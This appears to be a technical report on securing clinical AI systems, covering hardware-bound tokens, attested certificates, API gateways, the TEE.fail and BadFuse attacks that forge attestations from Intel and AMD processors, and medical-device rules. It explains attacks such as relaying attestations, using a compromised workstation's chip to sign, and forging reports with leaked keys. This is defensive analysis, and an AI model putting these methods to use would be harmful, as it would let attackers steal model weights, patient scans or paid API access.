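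The AI service verifies $P$ with the included public key and checks that the key's hash matches the one in $T$. It also checks that the proof is recent, matches this token and contains the address that the device called. If the service stores each proof's ID for a short time, it can reject a second use of the same proof, so copying both $T$ and $P$ would not give a thief access.

Mutual TLS and DPoP suit different hospital networks. Some hospitals inspect outgoing traffic with a firewall that decrypts it, ending the device's connection and opening another to the service. That firewall doesn't have the device's private key, so mutual TLS fails unless the hospital exempts the connection. A DPoP proof passes through because it is part of the request. But the proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so a compromised firewall could replace the scan and leave the proof valid. DPoP also requires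 more signatures, because each request needs its own. If a TPM took 100 milliseconds to make each one, the device could send at most ten requests a second.

Neither standard requires the private key to be in hardware. A program that keeps $sk$ in an ordinary file complies with both, and a thief who copies that file along with the token can use them anywhere. The certificate authority in step 2 therefore has to make sure the key is in a chip.

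### Certificates issued after attestation

Standards for attested issuance are less settled than the two token standards. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force was still drafting a format for including attestation evidence in a certificate request, and an attestation step for ACME, the protocol that websites use to obtain certificates automatically. Apple has supported that step since 2022 on iPhones and iPads managed by an organisation.

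Trzupek presents a DigiCert demonstration that uses a confidential virtual machine. The machine produces an attestation quote, and DigiCert's software records it in a public log, then issues a certificate with the machine's measurements in the name field. About a second later, a key service releases the key to an encrypted model. Trzupek calls this a real deployment but names no hospital or medical device.

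The certificate in the demonstration lasts 90 days, but its measurements describe the machine on the day of issue. If an attacker altered the software on the second day, a token service that checked only the certificate could keep issuing tokens for almost three months. If the service instead required a fresh attestation for each token, it would detect the change once the machine had measured the altered software, which usually happens at the next restart. The attacker would then lose access when the current token expired. Trzupek also recommends repeating the attestation regularly.

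### Dynaseal's one-second tokens

A service can also make a stolen token less useful without tying it to a chip. Zhao, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Dynaseal*, propose tokens that last about a second and permit only one kind of call. The design is for phones, computers and microcontrollers that call a large language model directly. It has three parties: the device, the AI provider and a backend server run by the company that made the app or device. The provider gives the backend an identifier and a secret key. A call then works like this:

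1. The device asks the backend for a token.
2. The backend writes down which model the device may use, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) and an expiry time. It signs these with its secret key and sends the result to the device.
3. The device sends its question and the signed token to the provider.
4. The provider checks the signature, enforces the limits and answers the device.
5. The provider reports the finished answer to the backend.

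The device never holds the long-lived secret. It also can't raise its own limits, because changing them would invalidate the signature. Zhao and colleagues report that this cuts backend traffic by up to 99% compared with relaying the whole exchange through the backend. They also claim it adds no delay for the device, which is hard to reconcile with the extra round trip to fetch each token.

Dynaseal's token is still a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it from any machine until it expires, and nothing in the design limits it to a single use. At the rate in Google's example, one second is enough for about 17 calls. Such a short lifetime also requires accurate clocks. If the backend's clock is more than a second slow, every token will have expired before it reaches the provider.

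Zhao and colleagues leave it to each company to decide how the device logs in to the backend. If the device uses a stored password, a thief can copy the password and request a new token every second. A key held in hardware would solve this. The chip would prove which device is asking, and the token would limit what that device can do. The paper compares Dynaseal's features and traffic with those of other methods but reports no attempts to attack it.

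### Four attackers

The table compares an ordinary bearer token, a token bound to a key in a chip, and a chip-bound token whose certificate the device obtained through attestation.

| Attacker | Bearer token | Hardware-bound token | Attested hardware-bound token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies an API key or token | Not stopped. The copy works until it expires or someone revokes it | Stopped | Stopped |
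| Copies the disk | Not stopped if the token is readable on the disk | Stopped. The disk doesn't contain the private key | Stopped |
| Controls software on the genuine device | Not stopped. The attacker can take the token and use it elsewhere | Partly stopped. The attacker can't take the key but can have the chip sign | Partly stopped. The next attestation fails only if the measurements have changed |
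| Relays another machine's attestation | No attestation to relay | No attestation to relay. Enrolment decides who gets a certificate | Stopped if the attestation covers the connection's key |

The disk attack is realistic for equipment that patients take home. *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor*, a July 2025 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that every version of two monitor models stored sensitive information unencrypted and that a configuration file contained an empty password. An API key stored the same way would be easy to copy. A thief who copied the disk of a device with a TPM would get the certificate, which is public anyway, but not the private key.

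This protection depends on the TPM being separate from the disk. For older medical devices without a TPM, Trzupek suggests a software or virtual TPM as a stopgap. A software TPM running on the device keeps its keys in a file, so a thief who copies the disk also copies the keys unless something else protects that file.

### Asking the genuine chip to sign

An attacker who controls the software on a genuine device can use its key without extracting it. Suppose malware is running on a radiology workstation and the attacker has a laptop elsewhere. The laptop starts a mutual TLS connection to the AI service using the workstation's certificate. When the service requests a signature, the laptop sends the data to be signed to the malware, which passes it to the TPM. The TPM signs it because it can't distinguish this request from one by the hospital's own program. The malware then sends the laptop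 the signature and a copy of the token.

The laptop can now keep using the AI service until the connection closes or the token expires, even if someone turns the workstation off. DPoP reduces this problem by requiring a signature for each request. The attacker could still have the TPM sign a stock of proofs with future times, which RFC 9449 warns about. Its remedy is for the AI service to issue unpredictable numbers that the proofs must include. The attacker can't prepare proofs before knowing those numbers, so access ends soon after the workstation goes offline.

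A workstation's signing key can be set to work only if the machine started with approved software, as a bedside computer can do with its model's key. This blocks an attacker who restarts the workstation with different software, but not one who exploits a flaw in the approved software after startup.

A daily request limit can still reduce the harm that one device can do. If a scanner normally sends 40 requests a day and the service allows it 100, an attacker using that scanner would need 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, to make the 500,000 calls in Google's example. The limit wouldn't protect the patients whose scans pass through the infected machine, because malware can read those scans before the device sends them and change the answers before a doctor sees them.

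A device-bound key still has an advantage over a bearer token, because the attacker can no longer obtain signatures once the hospital cleans the workstation. An attacker who had copied an ordinary API key could keep using it until someone realised it needed replacing.

### Borrowing another machine's attestation

In a relay attack, a machine that could not pass attestation presents a genuine report from one that can. Suppose the attacker's laptop has its own key pair, with public key $pk_A$, and asks the certificate authority for a certificate. The authority replies with a nonce $n$. The laptop forwards the nonce to a genuine scanner that answers attestation requests from anyone on its network. The scanner returns a quote over its measurements $m$:

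$$Q = \text{Sign}_{AK}(n, m)$$

The laptop passes this on to the authority. The nonce is fresh, the TPM is genuine and the software is approved, so the authority issues a certificate for $pk_A$. The laptop can then call the AI service as an attested scanner, although it has never run the approved software.

The remedy is to include the key in what the TPM signs. The scanner hashes its own public key $pk$ together with the nonce, and the quote becomes

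$$Q = \text{Sign}_{AK}\big(H(n \,\|\, pk),\ m\big)$$

If the laptop forwards this quote with a request for $pk_A$, the hash doesn't match and the authority refuses. If it requests a certificate for $pk$ instead, it can't use the certificate, because the matching private key is in the scanner. The certificate, the token and the signature on the connection must all be tied to the same key. If any of them isn't, the attacker could substitute another key. The enclaves that receive model weights use the same method when they put a temporary public key in their attestation.

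On machines with a TPM, this remedy has a weakness because the program that requests a quote chooses the extra data that the TPM signs. An attacker who could run a program on the scanner without altering anything the TPM measures could submit a hash containing $pk_A$. To prevent this, the authority can require a second statement, signed by the TPM, that the key was created inside the TPM and can't leave it. The TPM would never sign that statement for a key made on the laptop. The attacker could still sign with the scanner's chip, but only while controlling the scanner.

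### What AI providers accept

A hospital can use hardware-bound tokens with an AI provider only if the provider checks them. In a December 2024 comparison, Zhao and colleagues describe OpenAI's interface as limited to bearer tokens. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, offered signed keys with an expiry time but no way to limit which model a key could call or how much text the model could generate.

Some providers have since added parts of the chain. In 2025 OpenAI's documentation described mutual TLS with certificates that an organisation uploads. A hospital could run its own certificate authority and issue certificates only to keys inside its devices' TPMs. OpenAI would then check that the hospital had issued the certificate, but the hospital would have to check the hardware. The certificate would prevent misuse of a stolen API key only if the service rejected requests that used the key without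 the certificate.

AWS, which sells access to several companies' models, lets a machine exchange a certificate for temporary cloud credentials through its Roles Anywhere service. A TPM can hold the certificate's private key, but the machine keeps the temporary credentials in memory, and they can last for hours. Malware can copy these credentials and use them to call the model from another machine until they expire, even if the TPM protects the private key.

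Advice from 2026 suggests that copyable credentials are still the norm. Unit 42 tells customers to replace long-lived keys with short-lived bearer tokens and to send AI traffic through a gateway that verifies each machine. Sugue reports that Google's recommendations include spending caps, limits on which models a key can call, and login methods that resist phishing. Neither list includes a chip-bound token checked by the AI provider. Trzupek describes static API keys as the fallback for AI agents, which are programs that act with little human supervision.

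### A gateway that holds the provider's key

If the provider accepts only an API key, the hospital can keep the key on one server and use hardware-bound credentials inside its own network. A request from a workstation passes through this gateway as follows:

1. The workstation connects with mutual TLS, and its TPM signs.
2. The gateway checks the certificate, the token and the workstation's daily limit.
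3. It removes the workstation's token, adds the provider's API key and forwards the request.
4. It records the request and returns the answer.

No workstation or scanner holds the provider's key. If someone steals a scanner, the hospital can block that scanner's certificate and leave everything else running. The provider could not do this because it sees the whole hospital as one customer.

But the gateway becomes a more valuable target, because it holds the key an attacker could use to run up charges, and every scan and answer passes through it in readable form. If it fails, every AI tool behind it stops, so a hospital that depends on those tools needs a second gateway.

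Unlike a signing key, the provider's API key can't stay inside a chip, because the gateway has to send the key itself with each request. The key must therefore be in ordinary memory at some point. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that OpenCode Console stored its users' keys for AI providers, and that a breach may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of users. The company told those users to revoke their keys.

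*ProofStudio* (2026), which describes a website for writing computer-checked mathematical proofs, responds to that breach by keeping users' keys only in memory. The site stops using a key when the session ends, by default after 100 minutes. A hospital gateway runs day and night, so staff can't keep re-entering the key, but the gateway could fetch it at startup and never write it to disk. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running this kind of server inside an attested TEE. The hospital could then release the provider's key only to an approved gateway program, the same way a vendor releases model weights. The server's administrators couldn't read the key or the scans.

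A cheaper measure is to restrict where the key works. Unit 42 recommends network boundaries where the service offers them. If the provider accepts the hospital's key only from the gateway's network address, a stolen copy won't work from any other address. The restriction doesn't stop an attacker who is inside the hospital's network and can send traffic through the gateway's address.

Attackers also look for gateways directly. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes criminals who use Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected machines, to find AI services that require no login. They check what each service can do and resell access to it. A technician who turned off the certificate check for a test on an internet-facing gateway could expose the hospital's account this way. Muncaster reports that attackers also exploit flaws in the software that routes requests to models. Legitimate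 operators and resellers use some of the same routing software. Zhao and colleagues list one-api, a free program, as a way to share keys among users, and Unit 42 names it among the few programs that many resale services run on.

Unit 42 advises buying an AI gateway, but its parent company sells one, so the advice isn't impartial. The technical argument still holds for a gateway from any supplier, or one the hospital builds itself, because replacing one key on one server is easier than finding every copy on 40 workstations. No public account describes a hospital using attested certificates, chip-bound tokens and a gateway together in patient care.

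### The workstation's permission and the doctor's

A chip-bound token doesn't identify the user. On a ward, a dozen nurses and doctors may share one computer in a day, and its TPM signs for all of them.

The gateway therefore needs a separate token for the clinician, issued after she logs in. The gateway allows a request only if both the workstation and the clinician may use that model and she has access to that patient's record. It would refuse a radiologist on her own unmanaged laptop or a visitor at a genuine workstation. The log should record both identities so that the hospital can tell who looked up a neighbour's scan, not just which workstation they used.

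The clinician's token can also be bound to the workstation's key, so that a copy stolen by malware like that in Okta's sample would fail on any other machine. When she moves to a computer in another ward, she logs in again and gets a new token bound to that computer. The binding doesn't prove that she is still sitting at the machine, so shared computers also need a short time limit or a badge that locks the screen when she leaves.

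Devices send some requests automatically, without a clinician involved. For example, a scanner may send every chest X-ray to a model before any doctor has opened it. The hospital can give the scanner permission to submit images but not to read old reports or ask free-form questions. An attacker who takes over the scanner then gets only that limited access.

AI agents are harder to classify, because an agent may act for a doctor while running on a server she has never used. Trzupek proposes a signed credential that lists the agent's owner, the model behind it and the actions it may take, and includes a flag for shutting the agent down. He has submitted the specification to a NIST centre as an open proposal. If a hospital used such a credential, the gateway would also have to check that the doctor was allowed to do what the agent requested. Otherwise a junior doctor could use an agent to get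 a restricted record.

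## Forged attestations from genuine server processors

Attested key release and attested certificates both assume that the key behind an attestation never leaves the processor. In October 2025 and May 2026, researchers published ways to extract such keys from genuine Intel and AMD server processors. Anyone who holds one can forge attestations for software the processor never ran. Both results come from laboratories, and neither team describes an attack on a hospital. The Intel attack needed physical access to the server, while the AMD attack needed only administrator control, which a trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to withstand.

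### Memory traffic that repeats itself

A TEE encrypts the data that the processor sends to its memory chips, so someone who taps the wires between them sees only ciphertext. The attack called TEE.fail, disclosed on 28 October 2025, gets secrets out of that ciphertext without breaking the encryption. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, trace the weakness to the way current server processors encrypt. If $k$ is the key, $a$ the memory address and $x$ the data, the ciphertext is

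$$c = E_k(a, x)$$

The same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. If a location holds only yes-or-no answers, an observer sees just two ciphertexts there and, once one answer is known, can read all the others. A long random number has too many possible values for this to work directly, but programs often handle a long secret in small pieces. In its experiment, the team recovered the signing key by watching the processor sign one report.

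Intel's older TEE for PCs varied the encryption with every write, which hid such repetitions. Intel dropped this in the server version to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. It has since discontinued the PC version, partly because of its performance, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the encryption in existing processors.

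An earlier estimate put the cost of equipment for tapping server memory at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their device for less than $1,000 from used parts and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records electrical signals, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says the attack takes about 15 minutes, which presumably excludes building and fitting the device.

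The stolen key sits near the top of a chain. Intel certifies a key $C$ for each machine, $C$ signs an attestation key $A$, and $A$ signs the report with its nonce $n$ and measurements $m$:

$$\text{Sign}_{\text{Intel}}(pk_C), \quad \text{Sign}_{C}(pk_A), \quad \text{Sign}_{A}(n, m)$$

With $C$, the team could create an attestation key on any computer and sign any measurements. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate". $C$ came from a machine with every available security update, so a verifier that required updates would also have accepted the forgery.

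The result for AMD was narrower. On Zen 5, AMD's newest server generation, the team recovered a signing key that an ordinary program was using inside a protected virtual machine. This puts any secret in such a machine at risk, but the recovered key was not the one that signs AMD's attestations. Sakurai explains that Intel's TEEs keep their attestation keys in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them.

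### A GPU report from another computer

TEE.fail removed the link between the graphics processor (GPU) and the machine that supposedly contains it, but did not break NVIDIA's keys. In a system like Schambach and colleagues', that link depends on the main processor's measurement of the code that requests the GPU's report. If an attacker forges the main processor's report, that code can be anything, including a program that fetches a genuine report from a protected GPU somewhere else.

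Chuang and colleagues forged attestations for two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running software in Intel's TEE. One was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. A medical model released to such a machine would be stored in ordinary GPU memory, where the machine's owner could copy it.

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared weeks earlier. All three place a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory.

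| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the device does | Redirects memory addresses to reach protected data | Records encrypted traffic | Records encrypted traffic |
| Intel processors | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| AMD's TEE affected | Yes | Not part of the attack | Yes, including Zen 5 |
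| Equipment | Low-cost | About the same cost as TEE.fail | Under $1,000 |

*TEE.fail* (2025) is the source for the Intel generations. A hospital can't avoid the risk by choosing older or newer servers, because the three attacks together cover both types of memory.

### AMD's version-specific keys

SEV-SNP is AMD's TEE for whole virtual machines. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret behind its attestations from the first processors to support SEV-SNP, code-named Milan. The attacker needs administrator control of the server and the ability to rewrite its firmware, which the server's remote management controller can provide.

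AMD had planned for flawed firmware. In its earlier TEEs, one fixed key signed every report, and the firmware could get at that key. An attacker could install an old version with a known flaw, steal the key, and then sign reports that claimed the latest version. Milan gives each firmware version its own key instead. The chip holds a root secret $s_{255}$ in its fuses. Its unchangeable startup code calculates

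$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

as many times as necessary and gives firmware version $v$ only the value $s_v$. (The real chip repeats this for several layers of firmware.) Version 4 gets the root secret hashed 251 times, and version 3 gets it hashed 252 times. Someone who breaks version 3 can hash once more to get version 2's secret, but can't run the hash backwards to get version 4's. A verifier that demands version 4 should therefore be safe from every flaw in version 3.

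This defense worked against the first half of the attack. Shen and Qin's MilanLaunchy uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 to run an attacker's code on the chip's small security processor. Milan has no counter like Orin's that rejects old boot software, so an attacker can always reinstall the flawed release. But AMD raised the version number when it fixed the flaw, so the old release receives only the old version's secret.

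The second half, BadFuse, targeted the root secret. Once the startup code has read the secret from its fuses, the chip blocks further reads of those fuses until the power goes off, but it doesn't block writes. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to use that write access to learn the secret. The hash chain protects newer versions only from an attacker who starts partway down it. An attacker who has the root secret can calculate the key for any version, including ones that AMD hasn't released.

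A leaked root secret also weakens later security updates. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, for example, covers a separate flaw and specifies the minimum version that verifiers should look for in an attestation. A forger who has a Milan chip's root secret can write that version into the report.

### Affected processors and AMD's reply

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, lists three product lines for the first half of the attack:

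- EPYC 7003 server processors
- EPYC 7003 Embedded processors
- Ryzen Threadripper PRO 59x5 WX workstation processors

Shen and Qin demonstrated the full extraction on one EPYC 7003 model, the 7413. The Threadripper chips have no version-specific keys to steal, but a seller or supplier could hide malicious firmware in a workstation before delivery. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors have an extra check that stops MilanLaunchy, but Shen and Qin did not test whether these processors' fuses have the same weakness.

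AMD describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021, and says it is impossible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. AMD replied on 29 April that an internal expert did not believe "any action is necessary" on BadFuse, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which depends on a flaw already disclosed.

That reply makes sense for a company protecting its own server from outsiders, since the company can keep the firmware up to date and guard the chip that stores it. The reply doesn't help a distant verifier, because whoever controls the server chooses its firmware and could install the old release, extract the secret and then update again. Nothing in a later report would reveal this. Shen and Qin's main proposals, such as write protection for the fuses, would mostly require new chips.

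### What one escaped key could unlock

Someone with an attestation key leaked from a genuine processor can write an attestation report on an ordinary computer, fill in the measurement that a model vendor has approved, and include their own public key. If the vendor's key service accepts reports from any genuine chip, it accepts the forged report and encrypts the model's decryption key to the forger's public key. Binding the public key to the report doesn't prevent this, because the forger wrote both.

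Patient data are harder to reach, because the forger also has to get the hospital to send them. If the attacker can redirect the hospital's network traffic, or runs a service the hospital has chosen to use, a workstation that encrypts each scan for an attested server will accept the forged report and encrypt the scans for the attacker's machine. That machine could also return false results. A certificate authority that relies on attestation could accept the forged report too, and give the machine access to a paid AI service.

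The risk grows with the number of chips a policy accepts. If a policy accepted a million processors, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of leaking its key, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. If the policy accepted only two processors, the chance would be about two in a million.

The damage depends on whose signature the verifier accepts. Schambach and colleagues' system relies on Intel's signature, so TEE.fail applies directly to it. In the AWS demonstration with MedGemma, AWS's own hypervisor signs the attestation, so an attacker could not forge it with a stolen Intel or AMD key.

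### Attacks that the chip makers exclude

Intel responded to TEE.fail by saying that physical attacks of this type remain outside its threat model, which defines the attackers a product is meant to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations, as does its notice on Battering RAM, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* reports that the company released fixes in November and December 2025 as an additional layer of defence against another attack that it also considered out of scope.

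Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use TEEs because they don't trust the operator of the machine. The chip makers designed server TEEs for data centres and left physical security to the operator, so these customers rely on a protection that the makers never promised. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, add that an attestation identifies the software and the type of chip but gives no evidence of where the chip is. In their example, a genomics firm that processes confidential data in a reputable cloud knows where its programs run, but its customers can't check.

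Both sides describe the technology correctly but disagree about who should bear the risk. For clinical AI, the exclusion of physical attacks matters most when a vendor sends its weights to a hospital's own server, because the people the vendor distrusts control physical access to the machine. AMD can't dismiss BadFuse as a physical attack, however, because AMD's threat model includes malicious administrators.

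Three sites differ in who could carry out each attack:

| Site | Who could attach a device to the memory | Who could rewrite the firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Locked cloud facility | The provider's staff | The provider's administrators |
| Hospital server room | Technicians and contractors with a key | The hospital's administrators, or an intruder with their passwords |
| Unattended clinic | Anyone who gets in after hours, or a thief who removes the machine | The same people, and any remote administrator |

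The cloud facility is the safest of the three against TEE.fail, mostly because of the provider's incentives rather than cryptography. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering with a customer's server. A hospital has less to lose from copying a model, so when the hardware is in the hospital's server room, TEE.fail leaves the vendor depending largely on its contract with the hospital.

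A clinic is the easiest place to break into, but it may have no hardware that TEE.fail can attack. Intel's server TEEs need at least eight memory modules, far more than a small bedside or desktop computer contains. If a clinic did have such a server, a burglar could steal it and carry out the attack elsewhere without time pressure.

Physical security at a data center protects only the machines inside it. A forger with an attestation key taken from a server in another country can impersonate a server in even the best-guarded cloud facility, unless the verifier checks which chip it is dealing with.

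### Proof of who manages the machine

Sakurai's proposal, published in September 2026, is for an organisation to vouch for its own processors. Every major server TEE exposes a number unique to each processor, the chip ID. The organisation reads this number from evidence signed by the chip maker, puts it in a certificate, and signs the certificate with its own key. A verifier first checks the attestation in the usual way. It then accepts the machine only if

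$$\text{ID}_{\text{attestation}} = \text{ID}_{\text{certificate}} \quad \text{and the organisation has not revoked the certificate}$$

A report forged with a key from another chip fails verification because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the other chip's ID. On AMD processors, the report itself also contains a chip ID, but a forger can write any ID there. The verifier must therefore check that it matches the ID in AMD's certificate for the signing key.

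In Sakurai's prototype, the additional check took about 5 milliseconds on rented Intel machines in Google's and Microsoft's clouds, far less than the time needed to load a model. The tests measured speed and did not include an attempted forgery.

The certificate is only as trustworthy as the organisation that endorses the chip. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines and that nobody tampered with them before delivery. A cloud provider's endorsement would help a hospital that sends scans to its service, but a hospital's endorsement of its own server wouldn't help a model vendor, because the hospital is the party that the vendor suspects. The certificate also doesn't show where the chip is now. If the hospital sells a server and forgets to revoke its certificate, the endorsement remains valid for the buyer.

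Chip makers offer narrower versions of the same idea. AMD lets a cloud provider sign attestations with a key that identifies the provider, and Intel has a certificate of ownership for its processors. AMD's version offers less protection on Milan than it appears to because, as Shen and Qin note, the chip receives the provider's key through a channel secured by the chip's version-specific key, which depends on the extracted root secret.

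Rezabek and colleagues try to prove that the machine is in a particular provider's data centre. Their system combines the TEE's report with one from a provider-certified Trusted Platform Module (TPM) and checks that both describe the same machine. They built it on Intel servers in Google's cloud and proved it secure in a formal model, assuming that the provider guards the hardware. Sakurai objects that the TPM adds its own weaknesses and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a report.

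### Lists of known machines

Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which a service releases secrets only to individual processors it knows to be in safe places. This is the same as binding a model to enrolled chips and has the same drawbacks when a server needs repair. Several blockchain services were already introducing lists of known processors or location checks after TEE.fail. They had been particularly exposed because anyone with an approved TEE could join their networks from home.

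For a medical model, the vendor could keep the list itself and add each server after inspecting it. The list would stop a forger whose key came from an unlisted chip, but a hospital technician could still attach an interposer to a listed server after the inspection. The vendor might therefore also want seals on the case, surprise inspections or a server in a third party's data centre.

Second-hand servers are also a problem, because a previous owner could extract the key before the sale and use it after the vendor had listed the chip. Sakurai notes that a factory reset can clear old attestation data on Intel machines. The Milan root secret is in fuses, so a buyer cannot clear it this way and would do better to avoid these processors for any work that depends on attestation.

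### Revocation after the fact

A chip maker can publish a revocation list of keys that verifiers should no longer accept. In November 2025, Intel revoked a genuine key that the TEE.fail team's bot had used to produce fake attestations. The company told everyone who checks Intel attestations to download a list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after the attack became public. A sample checking tool distributed with the bot used a stored copy of the old list, so it would keep accepting the forgeries. A hospital system that refreshed its list once a month could also accept them for weeks.

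Revocation works only on keys that someone has reported, and a thief is unlikely to publicise a stolen key as the researchers did theirs. Sakurai argues that an organisation can withdraw its own certificate faster than it can report a problem to the chip maker and wait for a response. Neither kind of revocation can bring back weights that a forger has already decrypted, so a vendor that learns of a stolen key also needs its release records to check whether a server with that chip ID ever received the model.

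### Would a PUF have stopped either attack?

A forger could use a leaked attestation key even if it had been generated from a physical unclonable function (PUF). JANUS, the system presented in *Teamwork Makes TEE Work* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), therefore makes the PUF itself part of each attestation.

At enrolment, the machine passes the program's measurement $m$ through its PUF to get

$$R = \text{puf}(m)$$

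and a shared blockchain record stores a hash of $R$ together with the identities of the program and the PUF. At each attestation, the machine calculates $R$ again, signs it with the TEE's ordinary key and sends it encrypted. The verifier checks both the signature and the hash. A thief who has the signing key but not $R$ therefore fails.

The prototype connected an Intel server to a PUF on a separate programmable chip. No processor with a built-in PUF was available, and Zhang and colleagues left that integration outside their work. They report about 5 milliseconds of server time per remote attestation. This figure appears to exclude the PUF, since they give 14 milliseconds for the PUF and its cable connection. Their security proof assumes an ideal PUF that always gives the same response to a given challenge and that nobody can model, but the prototype used an Interpose PUF, the design that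 attackers had broken in 2020. JANUS hides the responses from eavesdroppers, but each session gives the verifier a new challenge and its response, so a dishonest verifier could collect these pairs to train a model of the PUF.

JANUS would have stopped a TEE.fail attacker who had only the stolen Intel key, but probably not one who still had the server. $R$ is the same every time for a given program, so an attacker who once read it and the protocol's other secrets from memory could reuse them elsewhere. The machine also sends a fresh PUF response in each session, but this wouldn't prevent reuse because the verifier has nothing to compare it with. A long random value like $R$ would be hard to recover with TEE.fail's method, but Battering RAM reaches protected memory more directly. An attacker with the server could also more simply let the genuine machine attest normally, receive the model and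 then leak its secrets through the memory.

Regenerating the root secret from a PUF would have stopped only one of Shen and Qin's two methods in the AMD attack. That method altered the fuses that hold the root secret, so it would fail if the secret weren't stored there. The other method made the chip treat the researchers' own firmware as the newest possible version and release the root secret to it. This would have worked equally well with a secret from a PUF.

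Adding JANUS might not have helped either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their PUF can't take measurements on its own if the TEE fails. On Milan, the attacker's code runs on the security processor that manages the TEE. If that processor also controlled the PUF, the code could obtain any PUF response the attacker needed.

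## Medical device rules, repairs and emergency access

A security check meant to block forged machines can also block a genuine one, for example after a repair, and in a hospital that can delay a diagnosis. Regulators in the United States and the European Union expect device makers to manage the risks of both forgery and mistaken blocking, but mostly let them choose the technology.

### US and EU rules

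Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to most applications to market new devices since 29 March 2023. According to the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, it covers any device that contains the maker's software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. It must also supply patches and have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, but the law does not name any security hardware.

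The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026, explains how makers can comply, though they may use other methods that satisfy the law. The FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly enough to include a device with a USB port used only for servicing. A clinic terminal with no network connection could therefore still fall under Section 524B.

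The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is the binding law in the EU. *MDCG 2019-16 rev. 1* (2019), from the Medical Device Coordination Group, explains the regulation's security requirements. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF describes this guidance as non-binding but the most widely accepted framework in the EU.

| Subject | Section 524B (US law) | FDA guidance (recommendations) | MDR (EU law) |
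|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Not mentioned | Cryptographic checks on users, messages and commands; no built-in passwords | Protection against unauthorised access |
| Code integrity | Not mentioned | Signature checks before installing and before running software | State-of-the-art information security |
| Key storage | Not mentioned | Protected keys; breaking into one device must not reveal another's keys | Not mentioned |
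| Updates | Regular patches, with critical ones as soon as possible | Signed updates that block a return to older versions | Risk management throughout the device's life |

The FDA advises device makers to use "hardware-based security solutions" for authentication and code integrity when possible. It names trusted execution environments (TEEs) as one way to contain an attack, but does not mention Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), physical unclonable functions (PUFs), roots of trust or attestation. The Medical Device Coordination Group's list of 18 possible security capabilities includes "Node Authentication" and "Emergency Access", but not PUFs, roots of trust or attestation.

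A maker that burned the same root secret into a whole batch of bedside computers would go against FDA's advice on keys. FDA also advises against using serial numbers as part of keys, since patients may disclose them. NVIDIA's Orin computers derive their identity key from both a serial number and a random secret, so knowing the serial number doesn't help an attacker, but a maker might still have to explain this to a reviewer.

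The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, does not cover medical devices, according to the software company ICS. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the MDR that would close part of this gap. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the changes would make cybersecurity an explicit safety requirement and add a duty to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. The European Parliament (2025) and the Council must approve the proposal before it becomes law. The EU's AI Act does apply to medical devices, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the Parliament and Council agreed in May 2026 to keep them fully within its scope.

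A valid attestation is not proof of compliance under Section 524B or FDA's guidance, although vendors such as Google Cloud sometimes claim more for attestation than either supports.

### A new main board at night

Suppose a CT scanner's computer runs a model that looks for bleeding in the brain. Its TPM has sealed the model's decryption key, and the computer also sends some scans to an outside AI service using a chip-bound token. At 10 p.m. the main board fails. A technician fits a new board and reconnects the old disk. The computer starts, but the new board's TPM has different keys, so it can't decrypt the model. It also can't sign with the key that matches the old certificate, so the AI service rejects its requests. A PUF that had aged too much to rebuild its key would cause the same failure without any repair.

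Both refusals are correct. To the vendor, the repaired scanner looks like a thief's machine with a copy of the scanner's disk attached to an unknown chip. The software is identical in both cases, so measuring it again can't distinguish them, and someone has to vouch for the repair.

Re-enrolment could work as follows:

1. The technician reads the new board's public keys and the certificate from its TPM's manufacturer, and adds them to the repair record.
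2. The hospital's on-call engineer confirms that the board is in the hospital's scanner and that the old board has come out.
3. The vendor's on-call staff check that the hospital has a licence for one scanner, and approve the replacement.
4. The new board creates a key pair and attests its software. The certificate authority issues a certificate for the new key.
5. The vendor encrypts the model's short decryption key for the new board. The large weight file on the disk doesn't change.
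6. The vendor and the AI service revoke the old board's certificate.
7. The technician runs a test scan with a known answer before the scanner goes back into use.

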